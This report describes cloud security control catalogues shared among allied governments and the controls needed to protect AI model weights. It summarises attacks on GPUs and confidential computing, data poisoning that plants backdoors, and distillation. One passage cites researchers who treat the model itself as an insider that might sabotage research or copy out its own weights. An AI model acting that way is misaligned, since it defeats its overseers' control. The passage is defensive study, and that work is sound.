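# Common technical criteria for trusted cloud providers: a shared control catalogue among allied governments for hosting AI

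## What a trusted cloud means and how a control catalogue works

Common technical criteria for trusted cloud providers are security requirements that several governments would share when each decides which cloud companies may hold its sensitive data. Each government now has its own requirements and its own rules for checking companies against them, so a company that sells to agencies in Washington, Berlin, Tokyo and Canberra goes through four sets of audits that cover much the same things. In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, proposed that allied governments pick their requirements from one common catalogue.

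Cloud security matters for AI because AI companies train and run their models largely on cloud machines. A trained model consists of its model weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service might therefore want to steal a valuable model from the provider that hosts it.

### What the provider can see and change

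In *Cloudbusting*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Sara Ann Brackett (2025) describes the cloud as metered, on-demand access to computing resources. The customer specifies a workload (a defined set of computing tasks), and the provider chooses which machines run it, moves it when hardware fails, and maintains the power and network. Customers sometimes rent a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a physical computer, but they often rent a more finished service, such as a database, that isn't tied to particular hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate discussion of this market, but AI has brought in neoclouds, newer providers such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. Brackett notes that neoclouds don't yet have a long record of security and reliability, and that a chip shortage could lead customers to overlook security to get capacity quickly.

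The provider runs the hardware and software that the customer's systems depend on. Without special protection, an administrator with enough privilege over that layer can read a virtual machine's memory, copy its disk, alter the software beneath it or switch it off. Encrypting stored data helps protect it from the provider only if someone else holds the keys, and even then the machine normally decrypts the data in memory to work on it. Providers limit their own staff with approvals and logs, which the customer usually cannot inspect.

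In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica revealed how far that access can reach when it reported on Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department. The department restricted who could work on its cloud systems. According to Brackett, Microsoft got around the restriction by using "digital escorts", who had security clearances but lacked technical expertise, to supervise engineers working on national security systems. Some of those engineers were in China. Microsoft has reportedly stopped the practice for the department. An escort who could not judge a command was poorly placed to stop a harmful one, so the arrangement satisfied the staffing rule but gave little of the protection the rule was meant to provide.

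Cases like this explain why Brackett defines a trusted cloud as one where customers can ensure that their systems are secure from both outside attackers and excessive access or interference by the provider itself. Many security rules deal only with outside attackers.

The provider and the customer split the work of security, an arrangement usually called shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers separate. The customer decides who gets an account, what data goes into the cloud and which systems can be reached from the internet. The split depends on the product. A customer that rents bare infrastructure has to patch its own operating system, while one that rents a finished application manages little more than its accounts, settings and data.

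Security can fail on the customer's side or the provider's. Brackett cites a 2023 study by the security firm Orca, which found that attackers needed only two minutes to start using Amazon cloud keys left exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. No certificate held by Amazon would have prevented that. In 2022, the security firm Wiz found that database services developed separately by Microsoft and Google had similar flaws, which the providers had to fix.

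A government certificate covers only the provider's part of securing a cloud service, so an agency that uses a certified service carelessly still has an insecure system. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the US programme for certifying cloud services, leaves the remaining security work to the agency that buys the service. It tells agencies to document what they configure, what they operate and which extra controls their own use requires.

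### One control and its parts

A control is a single security requirement, and a control catalogue is an organised list of them. The best-known catalogue is Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts its controls into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk. NIST still revises the catalogue, and release 5.2.0 added three entries in August 2025. NIST also publishes the whole catalogue in a format that software can read.

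The control on incident reporting, for example, has the identifier IR-6. "IR" stands for the incident response family, and 6 is the control's place in that family. The identifier lets a law, a contract and an audit report refer to exactly the same text.

The requirement has two parts, which FedRAMP's *Incident Response (IR)* reproduces from NIST's data. Staff must report suspected incidents to the organisation's own response team within a set time, and the organisation must report incident information to specified authorities.

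NIST's incident reporting control, IR-6, does not fix the time limit for reporting or the authorities to be told. It leaves a bracketed blank for each, called a parameter, and whoever adopts the control fills it in. myctrl.tools' *IR-6 Incident Reporting* records that FedRAMP formerly filled the time blank by pointing to the reporting timelines of US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. FedRAMP now points providers to its own rules on incidents. The blanks matter for any plan to share controls between countries. Suppose one government adopts IR-6 with a limit of one hour and names its cybersecurity agency, and another adopts it with a limit of three days and names its data protection regulator. Both could truthfully report that they use IR-6, yet a provider that met the more relaxed version might fail the other.

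IR-6 also has three enhancements, which are optional additions. IR-6(1) requires automated reporting. IR-6(2) requires the organisation to report weaknesses connected with an incident to people it has named. IR-6(3) requires it to inform the supplier of the affected product and others in the supply chain about the incident.

The last part is the assessment procedure, which NIST publishes in a companion document, SP 800-53A. Its purpose is to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes (NIST, 2022). The procedure for IR-6 appears in grokify's *IR*, a web rendering of NIST's catalogue data. An assessor must establish that staff are required to report within the chosen period and that incident information goes to the chosen authorities. The assessor reads the policy and the reporting records, and tests the reporting process. The assessor can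 also interview staff, including those who "should have reported incidents", to find out whether people follow the policy.

Both of those facts contain the blanks, and an assessor cannot finish the work until somebody fills them in. An audit report written against a three-day limit gives little assurance to a government that wants a one-hour limit.

### From catalogue to baseline to certificate

Each system uses only some of the controls in SP 800-53. A baseline is the set of controls chosen from a catalogue for a given level of risk, and NIST publishes baselines for low, moderate and high impact. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* summarises the federal method for choosing among them. An agency separately rates the harm it would suffer if its information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable, and the highest rating sets the level for the whole system. A public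 flood-warning site holds no secret information, but it is a high-impact system if an outage during a flood would cause grave harm.

The incident response family, which has 40 entries counting enhancements, shows how this selection works. NIST's Low baseline takes seven, including IR-6, and no enhancements. Moderate adds six more, including IR-6(1) and IR-6(3), according to grokify's *IR*, the companion page for that baseline. FedRAMP's corresponding lists start with the same seven. Its mid-level list has NIST's thirteen plus four entries on information spills, which occur when data ends up on a system not cleared to hold it. Its top list has 24. The other 16 entries, including IR-6(2), are not on any FedRAMP list, but another country could adopt them without writing new text.

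A certification scheme adds the rules for checking a provider against a baseline and giving it a recognised status. It specifies who may act as an independent assessor, how recent the evidence must be and what the provider may advertise afterwards. For instance, FedRAMP (2026) now requires most applicants to submit an assessment completed by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor within the previous three months.

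FedRAMP issued its Consolidated Rules on 25 June 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the agency will accept applications under the new "20x" route from August 2026, require everyone to comply with the rules from 1 January 2027, and stop accepting new applications under the older "Rev5" route after 11 June 2027. The rules sort services into Class A for pilots and uses with negligible risk, Class B for most low-impact systems, Class C for most low- and moderate-impact ones, and Class D for nearly everything short of classified information. The class shows how much security evidence a provider commits to supply, and FedRAMP stresses that it does not measure how secure the service is.

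FedRAMP's pages differ slightly on how its classes relate to the old impact levels. In July, FedRAMP (2026) told providers that Class C "replaces the FedRAMP Moderate impact level", while its guidance for agencies warns them not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for Low, Moderate and High. The two statements are compatible because an agency rates its own system, and it may put a Class B service inside a moderate-impact system if it adds controls to compensate.

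Germany has the same layers under different names. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) first published its cloud catalogue, C5, in 2016, and BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue* describes the contents as minimum requirements for providers, their auditors and their customers. The current version, from April 2026, has 168 criteria in 17 domains and applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). The catalogue is not binding in itself, but other rules can make it so, and heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that C5 counts as a legal precondition for many service providers. Because a catalogue becomes binding only through the laws and contracts that select from it, a government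 that shares one commits to less than it may seem.

BSI also covers autonomy from foreign control in a separate framework, C3A, which has C5 as its security prerequisite. France's SecNumCloud combines security and sovereignty requirements in a single certificate, with the sovereignty requirements covering where data is stored and who owns the provider.

The table lists the main schemes. Its entries for Spain, Japan, Australia and ISO/IEC 27001 (the general international standard for managing information security) are based mainly on a comparison in ITIF's *Technical and Legal Criteria for Assessing Cloud Trustworthiness* from April 2024.

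| Scheme | Country | Catalogue used | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | United States | NIST SP 800-53 (Rev5 route); Key Security Indicators (20x route) | FedRAMP-recognised independent assessor; optional for Class A |
| C5 | Germany | BSI's own, C5:2026 | Independent auditor |
| SecNumCloud | France | National list, including location and ownership rules | Approved assessor; the national cybersecurity agency decides |
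| ENS | Spain | National list that recognises ISO standards | External auditor |
| ISMAP | Japan | National list | External auditor |
| IRAP | Australia | The government's Information Security Manual | External assessor, who can reuse ISO evidence |
| CSAP | South Korea | National list, including Korean encryption standards | Korea Internet & Security Agency |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | International | Annex A of the standard | External auditor |

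In nearly every row, an outside body does the checking. The schemes differ in their catalogues, although these overlap a good deal in substance.

Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Certification and Auditing* says that certification schemes concentrate on cyberattack and often neglect natural disasters, human error and technical failure. That seems too harsh on schemes that draw on the NIST catalogue, since even FedRAMP's Class B list has controls for fire, water damage and backups. Carnegie's other criticisms are harder to answer. Certification is slow and expensive, it can delay new products, and governments struggle to audit services that the providers' own engineers understand best. Carnegie also points out that schemes divide the work unclearly between government staff and outside auditors, which leads to uneven assessments. A common catalogue would not fix that last problem, because two assessors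 can ask for different proof of the same control.

### What ITIF proposed

ITIF starts from the problem that countries often word the same requirement slightly differently, which makes it hard to tell whether a provider that meets one country's version also meets another's. ITIF quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, who told the European Parliament that country-specific schemes were producing "silos, market fragmentation and enormous costs", especially for smaller companies.

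ITIF proposes that like-minded countries give an existing or new institution the job of compiling a common catalogue of technical controls, so that all of them would be "pulling from the same suite of options". It has in mind the G7 members and partners such as Australia, South Korea, Singapore and India. The catalogue would be "agnostic in terms of the compliance framework", so FedRAMP, C5 and IRAP could all continue and draw on it. Countries could still require different numbers of controls for different levels of risk, but they would no longer word the controls separately.

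This modest proposal would not create an allied certificate or a common baseline, and Japan would not have to accept what satisfies Spain. ITIF wants governments to go further in separate steps. They would compare their schemes with international standards using a crosswalk, a table that matches each control in one list to its counterparts in another. They would then align their audit rules and, ideally, reach mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's audit. ITIF also recommends legal criteria for judging a provider's home government, arguing that technical standards cannot do this and that many Chinese providers meet them too.

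Governments already do some of the borrowing ITIF wants. Canada took a NIST text on assessing the protection of sensitive government information, related to SP 800-53A, and reissued it as its own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* reports no substantial technical changes and attributes the main modifications to differences in law and policy. In Europe, the middle "Substantial" level of the EU's planned cloud certification scheme derives from the 2020 edition of C5, and BSI then incorporated that level's requirements into C5:2026.

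The Canadian case is encouraging, but Canada and the United States are unusually close allies, and adopting a neighbour's document is simpler than getting a dozen governments to agree on a new one.

The blanks in controls like IR-6 create a further difficulty. ITIF claims that under a common catalogue "at least the controls would all be the same", which is true of their text but not of the time limits and named authorities that fill the blanks. Governments would also need to agree on those values, or at least publish them side by side. A provider would still benefit from a common catalogue, because it could build one reporting process that meets the strictest limit among its customers, but it would have to check its compliance separately for each government.

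American requirements have also changed since 2024. ITIF offered SP 800-53, which has over 1,000 controls and is central to FedRAMP, as an example of what a catalogue can do. FedRAMP's Rev5 route still uses these controls. Its 20x route has providers address Key Security Indicators, which cover matters such as restricting network traffic, logging changes and replacing passwords. From June 2027, 20x will be the only route open to new applicants. Anyone who now drafts a common catalogue on the NIST model has to account for this change in what new providers must show.

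### Checking the company or checking the system

In the Atlantic Council brief, Brackett objects to what governments choose to check. NIST's glossary defines trust as a belief that an entity meets certain expectations. A definition based on entities leads officials to check facts about a company that are easy to verify and seldom change, such as where it has its headquarters. Rules based on such facts can leave out the technical measures that decide whether a system is secure. They also reward companies for setting up proxies and roundabout legal structures. The digital escorts show how a provider can meet a rule about people while the access the rule was meant to control continues.

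Brackett prefers to base trust on continuous verification, using a "zero trust" model in which no user or device gets standing permission and the system checks each request. Brackett compares it to an office building where every room needs its own key, instead of one where anybody who gets past the front desk can go anywhere. A large part of the argument is that annual audits are too slow to keep up with attacks. A Google Cloud report that Brackett cites put the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation at five days, down from 32 in the previous period.

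Confidential computing is the most direct technical way to limit the provider's own access. It processes data in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. It also allows remote attestation, in which the hardware provides cryptographic evidence of which software a distant machine is running, so a customer could check the machine without relying on the provider's word. Brackett wrote in December 2025 that the technology was not yet widely available or cost-effective. Brackett also concedes that zero trust is a broad set of principles, whereas an auditor needs something more specific to test.

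A control catalogue can supply that. The argument for continuous verification is compatible with having one, and the two have begun to merge. Continuous monitoring is itself a control (CA-7) on FedRAMP's Class B, C and D lists, and C5:2026 has new criteria on confidential computing. Under the 20x route, FedRAMP requires Class C providers to run at least two automated checks on every Key Security Indicator, with six months of historical results, and Class D providers to run at least four, with eighteen months of results. Brackett's argument does count against schemes that treat a certificate as settled until the next audit, and more strongly against those that use nationality as a substitute for security.

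It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the company altogether, and Brackett does not argue for that. Facts about an organisation "can provide useful information". For example, the brief mentions that Chinese rules require technology companies to tell the government when they discover a technical vulnerability, which no automated check would find.

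## The technical controls that AI hosting needs

An AI host's servers, networks and login systems are much like any other cloud provider's, so a general control catalogue covers most of what it does. But an AI host also holds model weights and runs its work on accelerators, which are specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. The security features of these chips are newer than those of ordinary processors.

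### What an AI host has to protect, and from whom

While a model runs, its weights, the users' prompts and the text it generates are all in the host's memory. This data is readable unless the provider adds special protection. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who or what could read it: the software that manages the virtual machines, the host's operating system, another tenant, or someone with physical access to the machine.

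*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also counts a model's inputs and outputs as critical assets. An attacker who slips poisoned examples into the training data can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Attackers can also train an imitation of the model if they collect enough of its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

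The software that manages a cluster of accelerators is a target too, because it assigns chips to tenants, restarts machines and updates their firmware (the low-level software stored in the hardware). Many servers have a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets an administrator reach the machine even when its operating system is down. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's protections, assumes that an attacker may control this route.

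| Asset | What an attacker could do | Main attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model, strip out its safeguards or alter it | State; provider's employee; outsider with stolen credentials |
| Training data | Copy it or add poisoned examples | Outsider who publishes material the developer will collect; provider's employee; state |
| Prompts and outputs | Read customers' secrets or imitate the model | Outsider; fellow tenant; provider's employee; state |
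| Accelerator clusters | Read another tenant's memory, steal computing time or halt the work | Fellow tenant; provider's employee; state |
| Cluster management software | Take over every machine it controls | Outsider; provider's employee; state |

A host can protect only the information stored on its machines. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that make models better, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

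Thiergart and colleagues also treat the model itself as a potential attacker, a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy its own weights out. Their draft has no controls written specifically for this threat, although many of the defences against state attackers would also help.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is still the usual reference for how well a developer should guard its weights. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels by the attacker that a system could probably stop:

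- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state services.
- SL5: those services' top-priority operations.

RAND's levels depend on who could cause a breach, whereas the impact levels that US agencies use depend on how much harm a breach would do. A high-impact model could still have protection that stops only amateurs, so a government that wants to host valuable weights needs to know both levels.

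*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged in July 2025 that no AI company had reached SL3. This was an outside judgement, and nobody has published the audits needed to confirm or refute it. *Security*, a talk on data centre security, offers some support, reporting that some developers still kept model weights on their researchers' laptops.

The SL5 standard is the most detailed work to build on RAND's levels. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, issued version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force began in March 2025, and its technical group has about 100 people from AI developers, government and data centre companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe the threat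 as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, which means it adds guidance to existing controls and sets some of the values they leave open. The draft is a useful test of ITIF's idea because it shows how well an existing catalogue can be adapted to protect a frontier model. So far it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features.

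Other work builds on the levels. RAND's July 2026 report lists 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights and proposes five matching levels for them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level. *AI Integrity* (2026) applies the approach to tampering, with three levels that NIST would develop as voluntary standards.

### Identity and privileged access

An attacker who can log in as someone with the right access doesn't need a sophisticated attack. The basic control is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the permissions their task requires. Garcia's *Security Tips For Your AI Cloud Infrastructure* draws on tests by the security company NCC Group and reports that AI services often start out reachable from the open internet and on default networks with weak firewall rules. Researchers also write and run code in shared online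 notebooks. If they share these too widely, or don't separate test systems from live ones, an attacker may be able to run code there too.

Those are mostly the customer's mistakes. For administrators with access to the weights, Thiergart and colleagues rely on dual authorisation (AC-3(2) in the NIST catalogue), which requires two people to approve a sensitive action. They want the system to enforce this by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two, so that neither can act alone. At least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff tiers.

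The rule fails if the two people collude or if one cannot judge what the other is doing. Microsoft's digital escorts had the second weakness. The rule also depends on vetting, and the draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service without government help. Careful permissions also do little once someone can forge credentials, as attackers did in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft signing key.

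The SL5 draft also restricts what authorised people can run. Machines with direct access to the weights may run only programs that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write code on them interactively. This removes an easy way for insiders to misuse their access. Because these limits would slow researchers down, the draft lets them experiment more freely on other machines in the same closed network.

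### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone copies a disk, as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. Cloud storage usually encrypts data with a data key, then encrypts that key with a master key. With customer-held keys, the master key stays in a system that the customer controls, and the provider needs that system to decrypt the data key. If the customer refuses, the provider can't read the stored files. Garcia recommends customer-held keys for training datasets, which often contain personal or confidential information.

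Encryption with a customer-controlled key stops protecting a model's weights once an ordinary server decrypts them to run the model. An administrator who copies the weights at that point keeps the copy even if the customer later withdraws the key.

Some governments want encryption keys to stay in their own country, often managed by a local company. Brackett mentions a Google product designed for such a requirement in Saudi Arabia. Keeping the keys outside the provider limits what a dishonest employee there can read, and it may also limit what the provider can hand over under a foreign legal order. But the customer must then trust the key manager as well, and a break-in there could expose the data. An outage at the key manager could also stop the provider from restarting a model. A small local company with weaker security than the cloud provider could make the customer more vulnerable to outside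 attackers.

A catalogue should hold the key manager to controls at least as strict as the provider's. Thiergart and colleagues require the most sensitive keys to be kept in a secure part of the accelerator that the host computer cannot read. They also require traffic between buildings to be encrypted by two devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

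### Separating tenants on shared chips and networks

Cloud providers make money by dividing hardware among customers. They have had decades to learn how to keep those customers apart on ordinary processors, but they have less experience with GPUs, where researchers keep finding problems. Gu and colleagues cite studies that found isolation flaws in NVIDIA's method of splitting one GPU into several, and others that inferred information from the chip's shared cache.

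The attacks published in 2026 use a technique called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which uses such changes to corrupt the GPU's record of where it keeps data. The attacker can then read and change anything in the GPU's memory, and from there reach the rest of the computer. Two similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reach the main processor's memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge gave full control of a machine with an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card.

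The IOMMU, which limits what parts of the main memory a device can reach, stops the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks from spreading to the host. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* notes that computers ship with the IOMMU switched off to avoid compatibility problems. An assessor can check this setting in minutes, but only if a control mentions it.

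These attacks don't prove that tenants can break into each other's work on the largest AI clusters. GDDR is the memory on graphics cards, while data centre chips such as NVIDIA's H100 use a different kind, stacked beside the processor. The attacker also has to be running code on the same GPU or machine as the victim. A provider can avoid much of the danger by giving each tenant whole machines, which is common for large training jobs. Smaller customers who rent part of a chip are more exposed and the least able to investigate how the provider separates tenants.

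Even tenants with their own machines share the network, the storage and the management software. The provider has to keep their traffic apart and clear each GPU's memory and settings before another tenant uses it. SP 800-53 has general controls for this, including system partitioning (SC-32) and process isolation (SC-39), but the provider has to work out how they apply to GPUs.

### Limits on copying weights out

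Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the machines that hold the model weights in a closed area called a Weight Enclave, where hardware limits how much data can leave per second. Unlike most defences against theft, this limit does not depend on recognising the theft, for example by watching for unusual traffic. Even an attacker who has defeated every other defence needs a long time to get a large file out.

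The time needed to copy out a model's weights is their size divided by the permitted transfer rate. MiniMax-M2.7, which Asad and Grunseid used in their tests, has about 229 billion weights and fills roughly 115 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. Copying it out would take about a minute and a half at 10 gigabits per second, but more than ten days at 1 megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry around 20,000 words of plain text every second.

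Limiting outbound data works well when the weights are large and the useful output is small. Otherwise, the draft says, developers need other controls. A company that uses a model internally for research could probably live with a low limit. A cloud service that sends text, images and video to millions of people would need a much higher one, and every increase proportionally shortens the time needed to steal the weights. The draft leaves each developer to calculate a limit from the size of the model and the attacker it expects.

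The limit also hinders legitimate transfers. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and anything too large for the connection must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Their wider network has no outside connections, so a public cloud could not adopt the whole design, but it could adopt the limit for the machines that store and load weights.

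Bandwidth limits don't prevent distillation, because the imitator uses outputs the service is supposed to send. Garcia suggests watching for customers who make enormous numbers of requests, which may also reveal attempts to extract training data. Someone who spreads the requests over many accounts would be harder to spot.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation on AI chips

Confidential computing addresses the gap that encryption leaves while a model runs. NVIDIA introduced it on GPUs with the H100. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of how it works by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip, because the company publishes few details. Simplified, a session goes like this:

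1. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host's software never holds.
2. The GPU starts up. A small security processor on the chip checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware before letting it run.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it the keys that protect the traffic between them.
4. The GPU reports its firmware and settings, and signs the report with a key that traces back to an identity burned into the chip at the factory.
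5. The customer checks this report along with one from the main processor that covers the virtual machine's software. Asad and Grunseid add that the GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds.
6. The customer sends the key that unlocks the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

Steps four and five are remote attestation. They let the customer withhold the weights until the machine has shown what it is running, which is a large improvement on customer-held keys alone.

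How much of the path is encrypted depends on the chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the direct links between GPUs, so data moving between GPUs has to take a slower route through the host. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption in both places. A provider could use either generation and still comply with a rule that only required it to "use confidential computing".

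Brackett's objection in December 2025 that the technology was not yet cost-effective is now fairly weak for Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, with the protection on and off. Well-configured models lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering requests. Training lost 10–13%, because GPUs exchange far more data during training and have to encrypt all of it.

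Poor configuration reduced performance by 30–40%. With the protection on, each instruction from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a badly configured program sends many instructions. In one synthetic test, a program that sent about 181 instructions per step ran 2.4 times slower with the protection on. Bundling the instructions reduced the slowdown to 4%. The researchers didn't test whether the protection withstands attack. They also didn't measure training across more than one server, so the performance loss for the largest models is still unknown.

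Remote attestation identifies the software that started, but that software may have flaws or may itself send the weights elsewhere. Somebody therefore has to inspect it beforehand and publish the values that a genuine copy should produce. *PAL*M* (2026) extends attestation to properties of the models and data. *AI Integrity* calls for future standards to cover the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), so that users can tell whether someone has altered them.

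A compromised host might also combine permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues find no defence against this in current commercial chips. They also note that Blackwell still depends on the main processor for part of its isolation, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD chip can undo the protection on an NVIDIA one. Gu and colleagues list many such flaws, which the makers fix through updates. A customer therefore has to check that the machine has recent firmware as well as genuine hardware. None of this protects availability, since the operator can always turn the machine off.

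The most damaging published attack is TEE.fail, from 2025. According to SecurityWeek, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. Because the chips encrypt the same data in the same place identically each time, the researchers could recover secret keys, including the ones that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can run an AI workload without protection while the customer receives apparently valid proof that it is protected. TEE.fail works on the current type of memory, whereas two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type. SC Media reports that the attack needs only cheap off-the-shelf electronics. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

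TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, and chip makers generally exclude such attacks from their security guarantees. But a provider has physical access to every server it owns. Confidential computing therefore protects well against outsiders and remote administrators, but poorly against a provider determined to cheat or a state that can get an agent into the building. Customers could accept reports only from machines registered to a particular data centre, which would shut out keys taken from servers elsewhere but would not protect against people who work in that data centre.

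### Physical security, firmware and the supply chain

Remote attestation depends on ordinary physical security. General catalogues already cover locks, visitor logs and cameras, and SP 800-53 adds options such as double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. Thiergart and colleagues start from the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most secret intelligence. Two fully vetted people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and the rooms have no windows or wireless devices. Shielding stops equipment from leaking information through radio signals.

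A provider can't easily add all this to an existing building, so the draft tells companies to start years ahead. One weakness of the draft is that the company's own security chief would approve the site. The draft lists as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval, and allied governments would have good reason to doubt that it does.

The draft calls for protection on the chips that detects tampering and can erase secrets in response. This protection extends to the processing cores and memory, where the weights have to be readable during computation. An alarm on the server case would be cheaper and might catch someone fitting a device like the one used in TEE.fail, but an employee authorized to do repairs could have an excuse for opening the case.

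Firmware runs the chip's other protections, so an attacker who replaces it can turn off memory isolation and falsify what the chip reports. To prevent this, chips usually accept only firmware signed by the maker and record what they load at startup. This stops the host from installing its own version, but everyone then depends on the maker to protect its signing key and write the code carefully. Governments cannot easily check NVIDIA's firmware because much of it is closed source.

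A hidden change made during manufacture could get past all the controls described so far. To address this, the draft calls for inspecting important components before use, including with X-rays and electrical tests, and buying from approved makers. Inspection can find a counterfeit or an added part, but it is much less likely to find a small alteration among billions of transistors. NVIDIA's dominance also leaves buyers with few alternative suppliers.

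Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply chain. Incoming data is held in a separate area until software has screened it for poisoned examples, and people review whatever the software flags. They admit that the best available screening is not enough against a sophisticated attacker. For now, this control reduces the amount of bad data but gives little assurance that the data that passes is clean.

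### The AI catalogues

Three bodies have tried to compile their own catalogues of AI controls. The newest is the AI Controls Matrix, which has 18 domains. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released version 1.1 in June 2026. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) divides the duties among five parties: the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that orchestrates AI services, the application provider and the customer. This improves on the usual split between provider and customer, because the company that owns the model's weights is often neither the host nor the final user.

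The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) carries over many checks from the alliance's general cloud matrix, such as whether a provider reviews its audit policy every year. The more distinctive controls require providers to filter a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor would look for defences against prompts designed to manipulate the model, and for regular tests by people who try to break it.

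Those checks suit a cloud company that sells access to a model, but they fit badly when the provider only rents out chips, since it may not see the prompts. With confidential computing, it shouldn't be able to see them. A common catalogue would have to assign filtering to whoever runs the model. Otherwise, it would push hosts towards reading traffic they are prohibited from reading under other controls.

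Germany's AIC4 is narrower. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* presents it as an extension of C5. C5 requires a provider to manage risk systematically, for instance, and AIC4 adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI. AIC4 also covers subjects such as data quality, reliability, explainability and bias. It is therefore more useful to a customer who wants to know whether an AI service works properly than to a developer worried about model theft.

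AIC4 is voluntary and has no certification procedure, and BSI doesn't review auditors' reports. BSI acknowledges that nobody has settled how far an auditor can test a model's robustness. It has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test methods continues. C5 changed in April 2026, so an auditor who uses the two together now has to apply the older AIC4 supplement to the revised C5.

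NIST's project is the closest to the common catalogue ITIF envisions, because it adapts the existing SP 800-53. It began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

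The method is to take known attacks on AI, find the controls that counter them, and add guidance for the particular use. NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January, with examples about forecasting machine failures and screening job applicants. NIST assumes that an organisation already meets the moderate baseline. It selects controls that include preventing exfiltration (SC-7(10)), process isolation, firmware integrity and provenance. It also invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 doesn't have.

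Work on NIST's overlays has been slow. NIST planned to issue the first full draft for public comment by the end of June 2026, but as of early December it had listed nothing after the January outline. The overlay for AI developers, which would matter most for protecting weights, comes fourth among the planned volumes. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Even then the overlays will be optional, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

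Allied governments that want AI requirements soon would have to draw on drafts. The SL5 draft is the most useful on theft of model weights, but its requirements are designed to stop attackers that few commercial clouds could stop. A sensible shared baseline for most government AI would cover the same subjects as that draft with less strict requirements. Governments could reserve the full requirements for the few models whose theft would matter most.

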